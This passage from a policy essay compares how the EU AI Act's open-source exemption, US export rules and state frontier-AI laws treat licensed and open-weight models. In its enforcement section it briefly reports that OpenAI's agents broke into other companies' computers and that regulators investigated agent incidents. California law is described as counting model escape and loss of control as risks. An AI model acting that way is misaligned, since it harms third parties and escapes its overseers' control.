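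Copyleft licences qualify because the Commission lets a developer require others to share the model on the same or comparable terms. Permissive licences qualify too, even though they let a recipient alter the model and sell the result as a closed product.

The European Commission also lists terms that disqualify a licence:

- limits to research or non-commercial use
- bans on passing on the model or parts of it
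- user thresholds, above which a company needs another licence
- separate commercial licences for particular uses

Llama's rule about 700 million monthly users is the best-known example of such a threshold, though the Commission doesn't name Meta. Llama 4 would also not qualify for the exemption because its licence gives developers based in the EU no rights. The Commission applies the Act's own test, so Meta's defence that nobody had agreed on a definition of open-source AI doesn't help it here.

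### Licences that ban dangerous uses

The Commission comes close to contradicting itself on use restrictions. In paragraph 80 of the guidelines, it writes that a licence should allow use "without any restrictions" except those that ensure attribution and sharing on comparable terms. Four paragraphs later, it lets developers add "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate to the risk and not unfairly target particular groups of users.

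A model whose licence forbids only its use in helping to make biological weapons would lose the exemption under paragraph 80 but keep it under paragraph 84. Paragraph 84 is most sensibly read as an exception to paragraph 80, since it would otherwise have no effect. A developer who relied on paragraph 84 would also have good grounds for complaint if the AI Office ignored it.

The Court of Justice might still reject the exception. In recital 102, reprinted by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, the legislators accept that an open-source licence may require people to credit the original provider and to keep the same or comparable terms when they pass the model on, but they don't mention safety. The Court also usually considers a term's ordinary meaning, as the American judges did in the tomato case, and since 1998 programmers have used "open source" to mean software whose licence doesn't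 ban particular uses.

But the Court also considers a law's purpose, and the AI Act is meant to protect safety and fundamental rights. It would be strange to give a developer more paperwork because it had banned a dangerous use. I think this argument is at least as strong as the one from ordinary meaning, especially for a narrow ban on something like weapons of mass destruction.

Longer lists of banned uses are riskier for developers. Meta's ban on fake reviews would be hard to defend under paragraph 84, because fake reviews are dishonest but seldom a serious danger to the public. Berkeley's old ban on use by the South African police would probably fail too, however good Berkeley's motive, because it targeted a group of users. A ban on military use with an exception for one country's army might fail for the same reason. The AI Office would have to consider whether each ban in BLOOM's licence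 was proportionate.

A cautious developer can avoid the problem by using Apache 2.0 or MIT and putting its safety warnings in the documentation. It would lose little protection, because people often ignore the restrictions in model licences.

### The bar on making money

The Act also differs from programmers' usage on price. Stallman's camp lets people sell free programs, but under the European Commission's *Recital 103*, a component provided "against a price or otherwise monetised" does not qualify for the open-source exemptions. The recital makes an exception for transactions between microenterprises, which EU law defines as firms with fewer than ten employees and a small turnover.

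The Commission's guidelines apply this to several ways of earning money indirectly. A developer loses the exemption if it:

- lets academics use the model for free but charges businesses
- makes users buy support or training to get access
- offers the model only on its own website and charges for access or shows paid advertisements there
- collects users' personal data as a condition of access, except strictly for the model's security

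The developer may sell optional support, extra tools or a premium version, as long as people can use the basic model freely without them. Putting the model on a public repository such as Hugging Face does not in itself count as monetisation under recital 103.

The guidelines are more lenient towards businesses than the recital, which counts "the provision of technical support" as a form of monetisation, with no exception for optional support. Many open-source companies make their money by selling such support, so a literal reading would exclude from the exemption the companies that the legislators said they wanted to encourage. The guidelines are stricter on personal data, however. The recital lets developers use it to improve security or compatibility with other software, whereas the Commission mentions only security.

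The bar on monetisation has an uncertain legal basis, because Article 53(2) doesn't mention money. Courts use recitals to interpret articles, but a recital can't override an article or easily add a condition to it. The Commission can reply that a licence doesn't allow access if people must pay for that access. This argument is convincing for fees and commercial licences, but less so for a website that gives everyone the model and shows advertisements.

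### How the test differs from the OSAID

*Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, calls the Act's idea of open source "minimalist" because it doesn't guarantee access to the training data or the ability to replicate a model in practice. The paper lists code among the Act's requirements, but Article 53(2) requires information about the architecture and use, not code, so the Act requires even less than inno3 suggests.

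| | AI Act exemption, as the Commission reads it | OSAID |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Required | Required |
| Training code | Not required | Required |
| Training data | Only the summary that every provider owes | Data information |
| Bans on certain uses | Allowed if narrow and needed for safety | Not allowed |
| Charging for the model | Not allowed | Allowed |

The public summary gives much less detail than the data information the OSAID requires. In the Commission's template, published in July 2025, developers are asked to name the main public datasets and the largest websites they scraped, among other things. Nobody could rebuild the model from this summary, but it may help a novelist find out whether a pirate library was among the sources.

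A developer could therefore pass either test and fail the other. A company that publishes weights under the MIT licence but keeps its training code secret can qualify as open source under the AI Act without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition. If another company publishes everything the Initiative asks for but charges €50 for a copy, it meets the Initiative's definition but not the Act's.

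The open-source exemption makes almost no difference to the sepsis model, the example that did most to shape the argument over training data in the OSAID debate. The model does only one thing, so it isn't a general-purpose model, and the hospital would owe none of the duties in Article 53, whatever the model's licence. If the hospital put the model into a medical product, the product would probably be high-risk, and Article 2(12) wouldn't exempt it.

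### Two models and three licences

For some large language models, the Commission accepts a simple estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters, and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is there because, for each token, training a neural network usually takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

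Suppose an American company trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

It then trains another with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The Commission allows an error of 30 percent in these estimates, which is too small to change how either model is classified. The small model's estimate is about seven times the threshold for general-purpose models and about one-fourteenth of the threshold for systemic risk. The large model's estimate is nearly four times the systemic-risk threshold.

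If the company releases the small model in 2026, its licence decides its duties:

| Licence | Does it qualify? | What the company owes |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive, such as Apache 2.0 | Yes, if the weights and the required information are public and the company doesn't monetise the model | Copyright policy and training summary |
| Llama-style, with a threshold of 700 million users | No, because of the threshold | The same two, plus technical documentation, information for other firms and a representative in the EU |
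| Non-commercial | No, because it forbids business use | The same five duties as under the Llama-style licence |

The test concerns what the licence permits, so the Llama-style licence fails even if no company above the threshold ever wants the model. Letting nearly everyone use the model freely doesn't change this.

The treatment of non-commercial licences may seem unfair, because a university that bars companies from profiting from its work has to do more paperwork than a company that gives everything away. The Commission reduced the problem by changing its compute threshold after a public consultation. Its earlier examples included several smaller models that universities and non-profits had trained purely for research, and the Commission decided that these were not typical of the models the Act should cover.

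The company owes every duty in the table and the systemic-risk duties for the large model, whichever of the three licences it uses. It can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, but it can't claim an exemption based on the licence.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, 10 percent below the threshold for systemic risk. An honest estimate could fall on either side of the threshold. A developer that wants to keep the exemption has a reason to stop training slightly early or to choose an estimation method that gives a lower figure.

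### Can companies exploit the exemption?

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, who scored Llama and other models for openness, warned in 2024 that a test based on the licence would give corporate lobbyists a single criterion to target. A company could adopt a qualifying licence, say little about how it made the model, and still owe the authorities less documentation than a competitor with a closed model of the same size.

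DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, and the smaller number belongs in the formula. With about 15 trillion training tokens, that gives roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. R1's MIT licence also meets the Act's licence condition. Unless the Commission designates the model as a systemic risk, DeepSeek probably qualifies for the exemption, even though Stanford's researchers found the company quite opaque. It would not even need a representative in the EU for the AI Office to contact, although such representatives are most useful when a foreign company has no European office.

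A company could also use distillation to keep a model below the threshold. It would train a very large model, keep it closed, and distil it into a smaller one. According to the guidelines, the small model's compute total need not include the compute used to train the large one. It must include the compute used to generate private training data, but this may be much less. The small model could have many of the large one's abilities, and the company could release it under Apache 2.0 with the exemption. The company would still have duties for the large model if it put that model on the European market.

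A firm can also fine-tune an exempt model and sell the result as a closed product without anyone having had to document the original model. The Commission treats the firm as a new provider only if it changes the model substantially, which normally means using more than a third of the original model's training compute. Below that threshold, the firm owes no model documentation, and the original developer was exempt from writing any. Other parts of the Act may still apply to the product itself.

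These worries have good answers. The European Commission has ruled out the most obvious abuse, which was to call a restricted licence open source and claim the exemption. A company that qualifies has to let its competitors use the model for free, and it can't take the weights back. Few companies would give away a valuable model just to avoid preparing some documents and perhaps paying for a representative.

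The largest companies save especially little. Meta, for example, must document its most capable models anyway and has a large European office, so the exemption would save it little on Muse Glimmer. A small foreign laboratory that publishes one permissively licensed model gains much more. Legislators wanted roughly this result, and it is hard to call it avoidance when a company releases a model openly to qualify for the exemption, because the law was designed to encourage such releases.

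No company appears to have said publicly that it chose a licence to get the exemption. Constantin noticed that Meta had a weaker model open and a stronger one closed, but this has a simpler commercial explanation, since companies generally prefer to give away what they can't sell for much. The charge of deliberate exploitation is therefore speculative at present. The objection to the exemption itself is stronger, because the authorities lose the right to documents about training and testing, and the weights that the public gets, though useful, can't replace those documents.

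The Act could keep the documentation duty for open-source providers and allow small ones to write a shorter version, which would fix this with fairly little extra work. A developer that has spent millions of dollars training a model has normally recorded how it did so. The work would fall mostly on volunteers and academic groups, and a shorter version would help them more than it would help a company like DeepSeek.

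### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a provider can also be fined just for refusing a request for information.

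The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. The requests also showed that the AI Office expects providers to have already prepared their documentation and appointed a representative. Mätzler's firm acts as a representative for such companies, so it benefits if they take these expectations seriously, but it also sees the correspondence directly.

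The copyright part of this work matters most to open-source developers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, an August interview with the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had either not published the training summary or ignored the Commission's informal questions. Developers who use an open-source licence must still follow the copyright rules and publish the summary. Euractiv had earlier found that many developers disclosed very little or nothing about their data.

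After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' computers, the Commission also threatened to use its strongest power. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). This threat is credible for a closed model, because the developer can switch off access in Europe, but much weaker for an open-weight model, because people would keep the copies they already had.

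Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that in October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents involving their agents, and that lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reaches. On 16 November the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on its enforcement work, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Both companies keep their leading models closed, so these safety investigations don't test the open-source exemption.

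By early December 2026 there appeared to be no public decision on whether any particular licence qualifies for the exemption. One reason may be that providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, which gives them more time for many of the best-known models, including Llama 4 and the original R1. Meta's Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open came out in 2026 and have no grace period. If Meta claimed the exemption for Muse Spark Open despite its limited commercial terms, the AI Office could ask for the technical documentation now, and Meta would have to produce it or defend the licence.

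## American laws that count computing power or released weights instead

The AI Act's exemption depends on a model's licence. American lawmakers have mostly ignored licences and looked instead at how much computing power the developer used, how much money it makes, and whether the public can get the weights. Some American policy documents use the term "open source", but it rarely determines what a developer must do.

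### "Widely available" weights

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), has a section on models whose weights are "widely available", "such as when they are publicly posted on the internet".

That section concerned only "dual-use foundation models". These were models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. One such task was making it much easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

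"Widely available" refers to whether outsiders can get the weights, regardless of whether the licence bans some uses or the developer published its training data. Llama, BLOOM and OLMo would therefore all count if they were capable enough. The drafters didn't explain the phrase in the order, but it fits their stated concern about the removal of safeguards, since anyone with the weights can attempt that under any licence.

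The order also set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations. American cloud companies were to tell the government when a foreign customer used more than that to train a model. Later American rules kept the number, which is ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The 405-billion-parameter model from the European example falls between the two thresholds.

Biden gave the Commerce Department 270 days to study widely available weights. Its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on internet policy, did the study and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA concluded that there was "not sufficient evidence on the marginal risks" of these models to justify restricting them. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting some future classes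 of weights. In the accompanying fact sheet, NTIA (2024) called the models "open-weight".

This was a reasonable view of the models of 2024. NTIA claimed only that nobody had shown enough extra danger, not that it had shown the models to be safe. But waiting for evidence is riskier with released weights than with most products, because the evidence may be a disaster caused by a model that nobody can withdraw. Monitoring therefore works best when officials learn about a model before its release. Biden's order had required developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety tests, but Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, as Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes.

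### The export rule of January 2025

A week before that, the outgoing administration had restricted the export of weights for the first time. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The framework covered advanced chips and the weights of any "closed-weight" model trained on more than 10^26 operations. The Bureau defined a closed-weight model as "a model with weights that are not published".

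Publication therefore changed a model's legal status completely. Suppose an American company had trained a model on 2 × 10^26 operations, and that it was more capable than any published model:

| What the company wanted to do | What the rule required |
|---|---|
| Keep the weights at home and sell access over the internet | Nothing new |
| Send the weights to a Japanese company in Japan | No licence, if the recipient took specified security measures |
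| Send the weights to a Brazilian company in Brazil | A licence, which the Bureau would normally refuse |
| Publish the weights for everyone, including Brazilians | Nothing |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule could stop a company from sending a model's weights to one foreign firm, but it let the company publish the same weights for the whole world. The Bureau had two main reasons. It knew of no open-weight model trained on more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open-weight models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought that, "for now", the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. Small research groups could use published weights to study safety, for instance, and small companies had built many of the leading translation applications on open-weight models.

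Those reasons were about the models that existed in early 2025, and the Bureau said the government would keep watching. But the exemption had no upper limit, so a company could have published a far more dangerous model without a licence unless the Bureau changed the rule first.

The first of two notes to the rule covered people who trained published weights further. Their version stayed free of controls, even if they kept it private, as long as the extra training used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the number in the second note, whichever was higher.

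The second note exempted closed models from the licence requirement if they were trained with less computing power than was needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, judged by common benchmarks. If this threshold was 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained on 2 × 10^26 needed no licence, and people could add up to 7.5 × 10^25 operations to published weights. The fixed allowance of 2 × 10^25 mattered only while the threshold was below 8 × 10^25.

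The Bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if they could download a better one. As a side effect, one company could lift the controls on its competitors' closed models by publishing a stronger model. The rule also had the same problem as marginal risk, because each release raised the level against which officials would judge the next model.

### What export law says now

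Nobody ever had to comply with the rule. In May 2025, days before most of its requirements were due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce them and called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive". A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditor, found that the department had only begun to rescind the rule, although many people had taken the announcement as its end. The department said it had "announced" a rescission in one version of its press release and "initiated" one in another. In May 2026 the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, unenforced.

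The Commerce Department sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). It issued another rule on 16 November, but the law firm Wiley's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), says it concerns chips and remote access to computing power.

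Published weights don't depend on any of this, because an older, more general provision covers them. As of August 2026, *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of the regulations, exempts software or technology from export controls once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. The provision has exceptions for some encryption software and for files that let a machine make a gun, but none for model weights. The gun exception shows that officials can write an exception for published files they think are dangerous.

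The provision's test of permission differs from the licence tests used in Europe and by the Open Source Initiative. Price is irrelevant, since the listed examples of publication include subscriptions that anyone can buy. A ban on using a model for spam probably doesn't matter either, because it restricts use rather than the passing on of copies. But when Meta gave the first Llama only to approved researchers and barred them from sharing it, the weights did not count as published under the provision. Later Llama licences are harder to classify because they let most people pass on copies, but on Meta's terms and with no rights for the largest companies. Nobody appears to have decided whether these terms are "restrictions upon further dissemination".

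The government has much more power over a hosted model than over one with released weights, as a dispute with Anthropic showed in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company that it needed an export licence to give any foreign national access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all its customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). If people had already downloaded the weights, Anthropic could not have cut off their access.

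Lawyers disagreed about the order's legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found it plausible, while Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called it "novel and uncertain", because a customer who sends a question and gets an answer never receives the model's weights. The Harvard essay also suggested that the exemption for published material might help Anthropic. That argument seems weak because Anthropic had kept the model's weights private, though it would be strong for a company that had published them.

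It is less clear whether the government could order a company not to publish its weights. The exemption may not protect weights until they are published. A company would probably also argue that the order violated its right to free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing scheme should include protections for speech anyway.

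### Federal documents that do use the labels

Trump's officials brought the disputed term "open-source" back in July 2025. Their *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), available in AGORA, a public database of AI policies, has a section titled "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". It opens by describing both kinds together as models "made freely available by developers for anyone" to download and modify.

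By the Open Source Initiative's standards, this merges two different things. It did little harm in the Action Plan, because the government wanted to encourage both and attached no duty to either name. Officials said they wanted to encourage such models because start-ups could use them without depending on a closed supplier, and because American models might become the standard in other countries. A model with published weights can serve both purposes even if its training data is secret.

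On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order for a voluntary system in which companies show their most advanced models to the government for testing before release. The resulting framework covers only models labelled "closed-source", according to people who described it to Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). A covered model must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a risk to national security, but officials defined neither term clearly. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them once they are released.

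The government has not published the framework, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that much of the industry didn't know which models it covered. "Closed-source" presumably means that the developer keeps the weights private. But the review takes place before release, when every model is closed, so officials have to ask what the developer plans to do. A company that plans to host its model would be asked to wait up to 30 days for the review, and could fix any problem during that time. The review would leave out a company that plans to publish equally capable weights, even though it couldn't fix any problem after release.

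Officials may have left out open models to avoid slowing American developers, but they have given no public reason. In *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, Elizabeth Mitchell (2026) notes that Trump had met Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models, a week before officials presented the framework. The timing alone is weak evidence for that motive, since the head of the largest AI chip company has many other things to discuss with a president. Mitchell also reports that officials were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

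### SB 1047 and the shutdown duty

The sharpest American argument over published weights was about SB 1047, a California bill to make developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. Like Biden's order, it used a threshold of 10^26 operations, and Wiener later added a minimum training cost of $100 million. The bill had no test for open source, so it applied to Meta's models and OpenAI's on the same terms.

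One of those terms required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model. A company can do this by turning off its own servers if it only hosts the model, but not if it has published the weights, because other people can run their own copies. The early text mentioned copies and derivatives of a model, and many open-weight developers took this to mean that they could never comply and that publishing a covered model would be illegal.

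The developers' other main objection was about modified copies. They feared that if a company published a model with good safeguards and someone fine-tuned it to help with cyberattacks, the company would be liable for changes it hadn't made and couldn't prevent.

Wiener amended the bill on both points. From June the shutdown duty applied only to models and derivatives that the developer controlled, so it no longer covered copies on other people's computers. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, a modified copy counted as a new covered model if it was made by fine-tuning an existing covered model with at least "3 times 10^25 integer or floating-point operations". Whoever did the fine-tuning became responsible for the new model. In August Wiener added a condition that the fine-tuning must also have cost more than $10 million, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable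 assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care".

Some critics continued to attack the shutdown duty after the bill stopped requiring anyone to delete downloaded copies. In August the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune that developers would hesitate to build on programs that someone might delete. The objection about modified copies was better. The original developer still had to take reasonable care over any copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations, and removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

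How serious this was depends on what a court would have considered reasonable. A developer could have fine-tuned its own model for harm before release, as OpenAI later did with gpt-oss, and kept the weights private if the results were alarming. That seems fair to ask of a company spending $100 million on a model. But the developer would have had to guess how a jury might judge its tests years later. It also could not have kept lowering its risk after release the way a company that hosts its model can. The bill would therefore probably have discouraged some releases of weights, including some safe ones.

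Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that its rules did not depend on how people used the models.

### What SB 53 counts as deployment

Newsom commissioned a report from a group of experts, who emphasised transparency. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Wiener then rebuilt his proposal around their findings. Newsom signed the new bill, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the vetoed SB 1047 stricter than SB 53.

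The new law has no shutdown duty and no special rules for modified copies. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. A "frontier developer" is someone who trains such a model, and a "large" one, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The phrase "open-source" appears once, in a list of people state officials should consult when reviewing these definitions.

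Making weights downloadable clearly counts as deployment, because to "deploy" a model is to make it available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Customers can use a hosted model, but copying it usually requires the weights. The only exception is giving someone the model mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it.

People who fine-tune a published frontier model seem to have no duties under the law unless they use enormous amounts of computing power. Someone counts as a frontier developer only if that person "has used, or intends to use" enough to pass the threshold. A start-up that spends a weekend removing a model's safeguards uses far less than that. The original developer does not have to report on the start-up's version either, so nobody has to assess it.

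SB 53 also handles marginal risk more carefully than the export rule did. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes committed without human supervision, or a model that escapes control. A developer may ignore information that the public could already get from sources other than foundation models. A company can't excuse its model's advice on nerve agents by saying that last year's open-weight model gave the same advice. This prevents a series of releases from gradually lowering the standard.

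### Two developers under SB 53

Take two American companies that each have $2 billion in annual revenue and have each trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. One sells access to its model and keeps the weights private. The other publishes its weights under Apache 2.0. Both are large frontier developers, and these are their main duties:

| Duty | Company with a hosted model | Company that publishes weights |
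|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year | Yes | Yes |
| Explain in the framework how it secures unreleased weights | For as long as the weights stay private | Until it publishes them |
| Publish a transparency report by the time of release, with the model's intended uses and any conditions on use | Yes, with conditions from its terms of service | Yes, with conditions from its licence, if any |
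| Summarise its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators in that report | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, and tell an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Yes, and its own records may reveal them | Yes, but it will mostly hear of them from other people |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from using its models internally | Yes | Yes |
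| Protect employees who report dangers, and give them an anonymous channel | Yes | Yes |
| Shut down or recall the model | No | No |

Neither may make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The second company can carry out all of these duties, and two are lighter for it. It has less to secure once the weights are public. The law also doesn't require developers to look for incidents, and the reporting deadline starts when they discover one, so a company that can't see how people use its model will discover and report fewer.

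Some of the wording fits published weights badly. One kind of critical incident is unauthorised access to, or modification of, a model's weights that results in death or injury. Apache 2.0 authorises almost every download and modification, so such an incident can hardly occur under that licence. If the company's licence banned weapons research, someone who broke the ban might count as having modified the weights without authorisation, so a stricter licence could give the company more to report. Another kind of incident is "loss of control" of a model that causes death or injury. A company that publishes its weights has deliberately given up control, and a court would have to decide whether the phrase covers a copy that goes wrong while someone else is running it.

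The company's framework needs the most thought. The company can't promise to monitor users or close accounts, so the framework has to rely on what the company does before release. SB 53 lets each company choose its own methods but then requires the company to follow them, so it would be a mistake to copy the framework of a competitor that hosts its models.

Revenue matters more than openness. If a non-profit with $50 million in revenue trained the same model, it would need only the shorter transparency report, without risk assessments. An analysis of SB 53 for the California State Assembly lists this "less stringent" treatment among the changes to the bill. The non-profit would still have to report incidents, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers. Groups like EleutherAI thus get relief because they are small, whether or not they publish anything.

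### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the state was still considering it when California passed SB 53, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In that version of the bill, a developer deployed a model by making it foreseeably available for others to use, modify or copy, so publishing weights counted as deployment. The bill also banned a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

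Developers could have complied with that ban without controlling a model after release, by choosing not to publish it. The ban could still have affected open-weight developers more, because a company could have legally hosted a model that is safe only behind filters and account checks, but not published it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought most of the text close to SB 53.

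The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That deadline will be harder to meet for a company that has published its weights. If police tell the company that a chatbot helped someone plan an attack, it may first have to find out whether the chatbot ran on its model, with no records of its own to check.

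Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require large frontier developers to have independent audits every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Because the law resembles SB 53, publishing weights probably counts as deployment there too. The audits don't seem to require control that an open-weight developer lacks, since an auditor can check what tests a company ran before publishing a model, and how it protects its unreleased models, without access to anyone else's copies.

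### Are the same duties fair to open releases?

The best argument for these criteria is that they apply regardless of what a release is called. Under SB 53, neither Meta nor its critics would gain anything by arguing over whether Llama is open source. Legislators also don't have to decide whether training data is source code. A developer can usually tell before training whether the law will cover a model, because it has to plan how much computing power to buy.

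Outsiders can also check whether a model's weights are available for download. Training compute is harder to check because it depends on the number of training tokens, which the developer may not disclose. Outsiders can count the parameters in published weights, so they can estimate training compute more easily for an open-weight model than for a closed one.

Computing power is a rough measure of danger. DeepSeek's R1 used roughly a thirtieth of the American threshold, and capable distilled models can also fall far below it. California's legislators acknowledged this in SB 53, writing that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need another law. This weakness matters more for open models than for closed ones, because a later law can't recall released weights.

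The objection is correct that identical duties burden open releases more. Suppose both companies in the example discover, a month after release, that users can get detailed instructions for making a nerve agent from their models. The hosting company can add a filter that evening. The company that released its weights can't fix the copies already downloaded, so it has to find such problems before release, with longer and more expensive tests.

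But the extra cost comes from the extra risk, and it isn't unfair to make a company test more carefully if it can't correct its mistakes. The objection is much stronger against a duty that an open-weight developer can't meet, such as shutting down other people's copies. Such a duty amounts to a ban on publishing weights. Legislators may have good reasons to ban the release of some models, but they should then propose a ban and defend it, so that people can debate it. That is why Wiener was right to narrow SB 1047's shutdown duty.

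SB 53 contains no duty of that kind, so the objection hardly applies to it. If anything, the law requires too little of companies that publish frontier weights. It could require them, whatever licence they use, to test the model before release by fine-tuning it for harm and to publish a summary of the results. A company that only hosts its model would have less need for this test, at least while it keeps the weights secure.

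## OpenAI: what a lab is held to for the word "open"

American laws on frontier models apply regardless of what a company calls itself or its releases. OpenAI chose its name in 2015, and within five years it was keeping the weights of its best models private. Any duty to be more open had to come from something other than its name, such as its founding documents, a promise to a donor, a licence or its own safety rules.

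### The founders' promises

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015. They thought "someone other than Google" should develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. In their announcement, they wrote that OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world.

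The wording in the incorporation papers is more cautious. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) quotes the founders' commitment that the company "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". "Seek to" requires only an effort, and "when applicable" lets OpenAI decide when to make one. The founders didn't define "open source", so they may have meant following the Open Source Initiative's rules or just publishing some code.

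On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the announcement, Sutskever wrote privately to the other founders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, he wrote, because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, after Musk first sued.

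In his email, Sutskever used a persuasive definition in Stevenson's sense. He changed the meaning of "open" from published research to shared benefits while keeping the word's appeal. The email is good evidence of what the founders intended because he wrote it in private, years before any lawsuit, and admitted that openness was useful for hiring. Researchers who joined because of the public announcement had reason to be unhappy with it.

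OpenAI later warned the public, in its charter of April 2018, that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published. But safety doesn't explain everything it withheld. *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2026) describes an agreement of July 2019 that gave Microsoft the exclusive right to commercialise one OpenAI model for a year, during which the model could not be open source. An exclusive licence serves a commercial purpose, and this one is hard to reconcile with a promise to open source technology for the public benefit, even a promise qualified by "when applicable".

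Some people at Microsoft had understood the "Open" in OpenAI's name in its ordinary sense. In 2018, when Altman described plans for a commercial venture, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had funded "an open effort" so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

### Musk's lawsuit

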